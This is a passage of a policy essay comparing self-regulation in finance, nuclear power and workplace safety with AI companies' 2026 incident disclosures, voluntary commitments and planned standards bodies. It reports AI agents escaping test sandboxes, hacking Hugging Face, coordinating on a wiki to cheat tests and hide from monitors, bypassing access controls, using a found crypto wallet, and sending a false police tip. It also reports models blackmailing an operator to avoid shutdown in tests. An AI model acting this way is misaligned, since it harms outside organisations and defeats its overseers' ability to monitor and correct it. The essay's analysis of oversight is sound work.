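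About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly seven in ten were still working in it. The firms that hired them tended to employ other advisers with misconduct records, and misconduct was most common in places with many elderly or less educated customers. Some firms seem to have specialized in hiring advisers whom more careful rivals had dismissed.

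These figures show that FINRA's power to ban people does not remove most of those with a record, but they do not prove that its penalties fail. Some of the complaints were probably minor or unfounded, and firms sometimes pay a customer to avoid the cost of a dispute. Misconduct might also have been much more common without FINRA. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022), Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson found that some advisers with serious records got around FINRA's power by leaving its system and continuing to sell financial products under other regulators, such as the state agencies that license insurance agents.

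Penalties are also useless against misconduct that nobody investigates. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before the SEC stopped him in 2009. A committee of FINRA's board found that the organisation had received credible warnings from several sources between 2003 and 2005 but did not properly investigate the fraud.

FINRA later added a penalty between a fine and expulsion. Since 2022, it has been able to require a firm with far more misconduct than others of its size to set aside money it cannot freely withdraw. Hiring risky brokers therefore costs the firm money even before they harm another customer.

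The strongest penalty, expulsion, also depends on the government. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily prevented FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private organisation probably could not put a company out of business on its own authority. A joint body with FINRA's powers may therefore need a public agency to confirm its most serious decisions.

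### What the stronger schemes have in common

What a member would lose by leaving is a better guide to a scheme's strength than the size of its largest penalty. FINRA can end a career and still has many repeat offenders, while INPO had never suspended a member by 2007. A nuclear operator needed its insurer, a Bangladeshi factory needed its customers and a chemical distributor needed its suppliers, so each had to take inspection seriously. A chemical manufacturer, however, could leave Responsible Care and lose little.

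Members stay in a scheme when they would lose a lot by leaving, but someone still has to notice poor work and insist that they fix it properly. The offshore operators could not escape their audits, yet they often fixed only the paperwork. Embarrassing members seems to help when it is based on an inspector's findings and a harsher penalty may follow. Apart from the chemical accident study, there is little evidence that embarrassment works when both are missing.

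This evidence comes from about half a dozen industries. Nuclear power and stockbroking have the strongest joint bodies but also some of the most powerful regulators, so it is hard to tell whether the joint bodies or the regulators made members behave. Only studies of the chemical programmes and the Bangladeshi factories compare companies inside a scheme with companies outside it, and even there nobody has compared the same scheme with and without the power to expel members.

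Researchers could get better evidence by comparing brokerage firms just above the misconduct level at which FINRA can demand a deposit with firms just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Nash suggested comparing distributors that sell for members of Responsible Care with distributors that do not. The most convincing test would be for a joint body to phase in a new penalty, choosing at random which members face it first. With a few hundred members, the body could learn within several years whether the penalty makes them repair faults sooner, though not whether it prevents disasters.

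## Whether results should be public or confidential

An embarrassing failure does a company more harm if its customers hear about it as well as its rivals. INPO nevertheless keeps its ratings of nuclear plants secret, while the Bangladesh Accord publishes inspectors' reports on named factories. Each policy has defenders who say it makes members safer.

### Candour and blame

Airlines argue for confidentiality on the grounds that people who fear blame hide their mistakes. Engineers may look less hard for the next fault if they expect a report to reach newspapers and plaintiffs' lawyers. Confidentiality also lets firms tell one another about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

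Publishing results can lead people to improve the published number instead of what it measures. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons and hospitals then chose healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI company could likewise lower a published count of incidents by monitoring its models less.

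Those who favour publicity reply that secrecy protects careless firms, because customers and insurers cannot penalise a firm they cannot tell apart from its rivals. In the ten-firm example from the beginning, no firm would spend 6 a year to halve its 10% risk of an accident, because an accident cost it only 100. It would have invested if an accident had cost it more than 120, because 5% of 120 is 6. Publicity would make the investment worthwhile if it shifted a little over 20 of the 180 that an accident cost rivals onto the firm at fault. That would not happen if outsiders reacted to bad news about one firm by distrusting all ten.

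### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence for making results public comes from the American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. Each release described the employer's violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

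In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) measured how these releases affected other employers nearby. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. Chance therefore largely decided which side of the cutoff a case fell on.

An earlier version, Johnson (2017), sets out the calculation. It covers workplaces in the same sector as the penalised employer and within 5 kilometres of it. At later inspections these workplaces had 0.45 fewer violations if the employer's penalty had been just above the cutoff than if it had been just below. But OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Johnson allowed for this by dividing one figure by the other:

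effect of one press release = 0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Workplaces near an employer just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, and a press release cut that number by 73%. Earlier research found that inspecting a workplace cuts its own later violations by 28% to 48%. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, which makes a local change a less likely explanation for the 73% drop.

Johnson calculated in 2017 that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In the published paper, the figure is 210. The increase probably comes from counting workplaces farther away, since Johnson's 2022 slides show improvements up to 50 kilometres from the named employer.

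The size of the effect is uncertain. An appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* estimates that crossing the cutoff reduced violations by 0.43, with a margin of error from no reduction to about 0.9. The 2017 figures for serious accidents are harder to believe. Inspections prompted by a death, or by an accident that hospitalized at least three workers, were 47% less common near employers just above the cutoff. Since crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about a quarter, each release would have had to prevent more accidents than would otherwise have happened. Publicity may well have prevented some injuries, but these figures do not show how many.

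Employers may have reacted because they feared the same publicity, or because they learned from the press release which violations OSHA was looking for. Learning OSHA's priorities probably doesn't explain the whole reaction, because other kinds of violation fell at least as much as those the release described.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, where workers could use the bad publicity to demand changes. Customers sometimes reacted too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared press releases more than fines.

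A joint body that named careless members might achieve less than OSHA did with its press releases, because OSHA was also announcing a large fine to neighbouring employers and could inspect them next.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Giving safety results more publicity can matter even when they are already public. American mine owners have to report injuries to the mine safety regulator, which posts them online with its inspectors' citations. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to repeat this information to their investors, and to file a separate notice whenever an inspector found an imminent danger.

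Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that 151 owners had to file. After the law took effect, their mines received about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour than the comparison would predict, and had 13% fewer injuries.

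Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity compared with the other mines. The fall is some evidence that the mines changed how they worked, and not just how they recorded injuries.

Investors seem to have noticed the filings. When a danger notice appeared in a company's filing as well as on the regulator's website, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when it appeared on the website alone. The typical fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger.

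This comparison is weaker than Johnson's because the mines that had to make the new disclosures were not chosen at random. In April 2010, three months before the law passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A listed company owned the mine, and the disaster might have made other listed companies more careful even without the law. Still, the investors' reaction suggests that the filings gave owners another reason to be careful.

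In both studies, a government agency found the violations and either published them itself or made companies publish them. Neither study tested what happens when rivals agree to publish their own results. A company can leave such an agreement or stop looking for faults, whereas an employer could not opt out of an OSHA press release.

### Who needs to see what, and how soon

Supporters of publication and supporters of confidentiality are often arguing about different kinds of information. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, finds a password online and uses it to enter a hospital's database. A raw incident report would contain the record of what the agent did and an engineer's explanation. An audit finding might be an inspector's conclusion that the agent's developer does not monitor which websites its agents visit. A rating might be a grade of 3 out of 5 for the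 developer. An aggregate statistic might be that all developers together had 40 such break-ins last year.

| Kind of result | Who needs it most | How soon | Reason to keep it confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw incident report | The organisation harmed, the regulator, engineers at other firms | Hours or days | Strong: it may identify staff or reveal a weakness |
| Audit finding | The regulator, people exposed to the danger, customers | Weeks | Weaker once the firm has had time to fix the fault |
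| Rating of a firm | Customers, insurers, investors | Before they next buy, insure or invest | Moderate: inspectors may become more lenient |
| Aggregate statistic | Legislators, researchers, the public | Every few months | Very little |

The studies of OSHA and the mines concern inspection findings and safety records of named companies, while the airlines' experience, the main evidence for confidentiality, concerns raw reports from pilots and controllers. The cases for publication and confidentiality can therefore both be right. A joint body could protect employees who report mistakes and still publish what its inspectors find at the company.

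Ratings are the hardest case. Publishing them might make inspectors more lenient, as wide circulation of reports once did at INPO. But customers can't use secret ratings to choose between suppliers. One compromise is to publish only what inspectors can count, such as overdue repairs, and keep their judgements of managers private.

Aggregate statistics are the easiest results to publish, but they can hide a bad performer. If nine members have one leak each and the tenth has 31, the average is four.

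Raw reports can be partly public and partly confidential. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes what an incident report should include from what a developer should keep for investigators who ask. The material includes logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system and details of the tools it used. With these, investigators can tell whether the fault came from the model's training, a malicious instruction it encountered or a misunderstanding of the user's request.

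### How AI companies disclosed their incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI models escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach that month. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical account in August, on the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis.

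Outsiders therefore learned a lot about the breach, but OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly a week of events, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR must weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access to it.

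OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. For about two months, its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement.

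The wiki case also suggests that a legal duty to report helps. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission received a report on the wiki, but it would not say when, so OpenAI may have sent the report only after the press found out.

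On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six more cases. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can now flag a case for review. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve another organisation, can take longer. Outsiders most need to know about these complex cases, though OpenAI can warn the other organisation before publishing.

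OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. On 26 June, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online and had no permission to use. OpenAI did not discover this until September, so a reporting deadline would have made no difference in July or August. In another June case, a model bypassed the access controls of a government statistics website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader scoring the model's work did not consistently flag this.

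In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The argument that confidentiality encourages candour does not justify such a delay. A public announcement might have revealed a weakness before the government could fix it, but a private call to the portal's operators would have let them check for damage. The delay could have been due to late detection, late notification or both.

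Anthropic reported a similar problem on 9 October 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it said its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. In that time, a more believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

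OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic suspended live access for its internal evaluations. The companies might have taken these precautions after discovering the incidents even if they had published nothing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

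The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have good reasons to withhold some information, such as a customer's private data or an unfixed security flaw, even from a trusted evaluator. But an evaluator that hears only what managers approve may miss problems that worry employees. Written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would reduce the risk for both sides.

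The dispute also shows how AI companies differ from airlines, where the pilots' union and the regulator help decide which reports to protect. Under OpenAI's framework, an employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays with people who may have a reason to keep it quiet. Nobody has measured whether the dismissals made staff less willing to report problems.

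### Counting incidents that companies choose to report

The published cases show that AI companies will sometimes reveal embarrassing failures when no American law requires it. Readers cannot tell from these cases how many failures the companies missed or withheld, or which company's models are safest.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts are not a reliable way to compare how often the two companies' models misbehave. Many of the public descriptions were also too brief for METR to judge easily how serious an incident was. Companies shared two more incidents on condition of anonymity, which suggests that they will share some cases confidentially that they would not make public.

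Some of this will change if governments can check what companies report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the Hugging Face and wiki incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, says that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Investors could compare mining companies because inspectors visited every mine and recorded violations under the same rules, whereas AI companies still decide what counts as an incident.

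## What AI companies have agreed with one another, and what they have done

AI companies were making safety agreements in 2023, three years before their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Researchers have checked whether the companies kept some of these agreements, but no study has measured whether any of them prevented accidents or misuse.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* set out their promise of better tests for the most capable models and a public library of safety solutions for the whole industry. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum says its tasks are to support standards, advance research and help governments and companies share information.

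The Forum has published papers on how to test models for dangerous abilities. Its members and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research, about a tenth of one year's budget at the nuclear operators' institute. The Forum does not inspect or rate its members, so outsiders learn little about a company's safety from its membership.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company finds that a certain phrasing makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can tell the others, which can check whether the same phrasing works on their models.

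It is hard to tell how much the members have used this agreement. The airlines' data-sharing system publishes how many companies take part and how many reports it holds, but the Forum does not appear to have released similar figures. The Forum director's testimony about antitrust suggests that members held back information on at least one subject, the copying of models through their outputs.

It is also unclear whether members warned one another in 2026 that models were escaping from test environments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed such incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An early warning from one might have helped the other two.

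### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests for misbehaviour on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in simulated situations. Two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing than Anthropic's Claude models to help users who asked about making drugs or weapons or planning terrorist attacks. A third, o3, behaved as well as the Claude models or better in most of the tests. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

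OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a test designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but they were easier to talk out of their safety rules than o3 and o4-mini were.

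Each company let the other publish unflattering findings about it, which the nuclear operators have never done. The tests found weaknesses each company could work on. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not delay their release, and neither company had promised to fix what the other found. Each had designed its tests with its own models in mind, which makes the comparisons uneven.

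OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-5, did better on several of these problems. But the company had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out, so the exercise probably does not explain much of the improvement.

That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for safety tests.

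### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including the Forum's four founders, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to let experts attack their models before release, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

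In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because it may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. A company could also earn a high score by describing mediocre practices in detail. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how safely the companies behaved.

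In March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but published no safety report on it for about three weeks. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google had described the first version as experimental, and the commitments did not make clear whether an experimental version counted as a release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies by February 2025. Each policy was to explain how the company would test for severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

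METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that signed later, and 12 companies with published policies. At least eight signatories therefore had no published policy at the time. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on time and promised a revision within three months, but took about six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A policy that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by imitating their rivals. The companies generally had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified when they would pause development.

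The SaferAI study graded companies' written policies but not their practices. A company might test its models thoroughly despite having a vague policy, or ignore an excellent policy under commercial pressure.

By July 2026 the policies had become fuller. But *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that they had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies were updating their policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the recent improvement may not be due to the promises made in Seoul.

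### Anthropic loosens its own commitment

In September 2023, before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made a stricter promise not to train models beyond certain levels of ability until it had the safety measures they would need. It dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now promises to be at least as careful as its competitors, and to delay a model if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

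Anthropic cited its rivals' pace as the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and its plans to reduce them.

Kaplan has a point, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to careless ones. But rivals can use the same argument. In April 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its own safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. If every company may lower its standards to match the others, one careless company can lead all of them to do so. Anthropic's change is also in tension with the promise it made in Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse the change.

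The retreat is a real example of the dilemma in the ten-firm calculation. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down together.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

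The accord describes four layers of control and audit. The White House announced dates for these layers on 3 December, after officials had met the companies. The table combines the terms Mascellino describes with the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it out of systems it should not enter | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
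| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing the work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Suppose a company has an internal control that blocks its agents from the live internet during tests. The internal team would try to get past the block, and the auditor would check whether the team had tried hard enough. If the block let agents through and the engineers were slow to fix it, the board committee could order the repair.

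This is a sensible arrangement, and banks use something similar. It gives a worried engineer or auditor a way to reach the board without going through the managers who want to release the model. How well it works will depend on details that the companies can largely choose. They hire their own auditors, and the standards due in January are "minimum internal standards", which may differ between companies. None of the published deadlines covers telling the public what the auditors find.

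The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

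A company that ignored the accord might still face some consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. The Commission might have a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but its case would be much weaker against a company that hired an auditor and ignored the advice.

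The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the December commitments. The companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors, but promised only to "aim" for the board meetings. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them. Even if all six companies do, that will show only that the teams, auditors and standards exist. To learn whether they help, researchers would need to measure something before and after, such as how often models enter systems without permission and how quickly the company notices.

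The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Three of them were already planning a separate organisation to do that.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would set standards for AI and test the most powerful models before their release (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' body. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the tests would need expensive computers and highly paid experts.

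For a while the government seemed likely to take part. Later in July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this kind. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of what happened next, summarising reporting by The Information. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly questioned new controls on AI. After the order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Zuckerberg and Huang later signed the accord, which no regulator backed.

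The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing the body before Amodei's essay of 12 September. By late September they had a tentative name for it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

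The planned body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide which auditors are qualified, and specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. These tasks match several weaknesses in the record so far. For example, a common reporting rule might have settled whether OpenAI should have disclosed the German wiki case, and clearer rules on existing promises could settle cases like Google's late safety report.

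The accord requires signatories to hire auditors by 31 December, possibly before there is a body to certify them. If that body later sets demanding qualifications, some companies may have to replace the auditors they have just hired, so they might prefer to lobby for easier qualifications.

The working group has not settled whether the authority should run tests itself. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tests some models, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up. They want the authority to run further tests, although nobody has decided how the two organisations would divide the work.

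The choice of leaders is also undecided. Candidates discussed in September included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, one under Biden and one under Trump. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

Meta and many developers of open models would be outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would decide which models qualify, so its founders could influence which competitors it tests. Some people in the industry fear that developers of open models will have little say in the rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the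 leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to his largest rivals writing them.

Supporters could reply that the largest companies make the most capable models and know most about testing them, and that getting every developer to agree may take a long time. That is a reasonable argument for starting with three companies, but not for letting those three control the rules once others have to follow them.

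The planned standards body's main weakness is enforcement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan with no stated powers to punish a member. Stockbroking firms generally have to belong to FINRA, but an AI company would be free not to join this body. A member that disliked a test result could leave and release its model anyway, unless its customers or insurers insisted on membership.

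Someone involved in the earlier work of the Frontier Model Forum did not expect much from another organisation, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new body, which may not solve the underlying problem. In early December there was still no sign that the authority had launched, so it had not published a standard or tested a model.

### Proposals to slow down together

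In his September essay, Amodei went beyond common tests and asked companies to hold back the most advanced systems so that researchers would have time to understand the dangers. His rivals welcomed the essay, but Trump called the fears "a hoax", according to Claims Journal, and Huang called such warnings irresponsible.

On 23 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council that the company would slow down. He and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". If so, the pause is the largest sacrifice for safety that any of these companies has reported. But this is OpenAI's own account, and a company might also pause to fix faults that would have hurt its business. OpenAI kept launching products, and on 29 September it presented a range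 of them, including a new personal assistant, designed to let AI act more independently.

Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only when they have adequate safeguards. The companies would need a common way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

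Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, usually a word or part of one. In later stages, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to make it better at solving problems and following instructions. Perplexity measures only what the model learned in pretraining. To calculate it, researchers show the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next:

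loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct fragment)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have 1.

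OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this enormous gain in ability came with a drop in perplexity from only about 2.7 to 2.1.

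Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on perplexity would prevent a company that finds a more efficient training method from building a stronger model with the same computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who makes this point, though he is not sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

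Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks perplexity would make a poor limit on its own, mainly because it doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on perplexity would have treated them as equals. On an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses, however, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

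Companies that reached the limit could therefore keep improving their models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns in the post that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to worry is that a model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, overall ability at the same quality of pretraining still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Improvements that now take a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies exactly to those companies, because under a limit they would put more effort into the later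 stages of training.

Another difficulty is that each company tests its models on its own code. Some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI may not mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. The loss also depends on how a company divides text into fragments. A company that wanted more room under the limit could test its model on unusually unpredictable code, which would make the model look weaker.

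An outside organisation could solve much of this by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text. It would need access to models at an early stage, which the companies guard closely. Kaplan's post includes a role for outside evaluators working inside the companies, but according to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's two essays do not.

So far the companies have exchanged figures. Publishing them had a drawback for each company, since competitors can now see more clearly how its training is going. But by early December the companies had not agreed on a lower limit for loss, or on what safeguards would let a company go below it. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki was still arguing that "we must establish a stopping point".

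### A joint statement on cryptography

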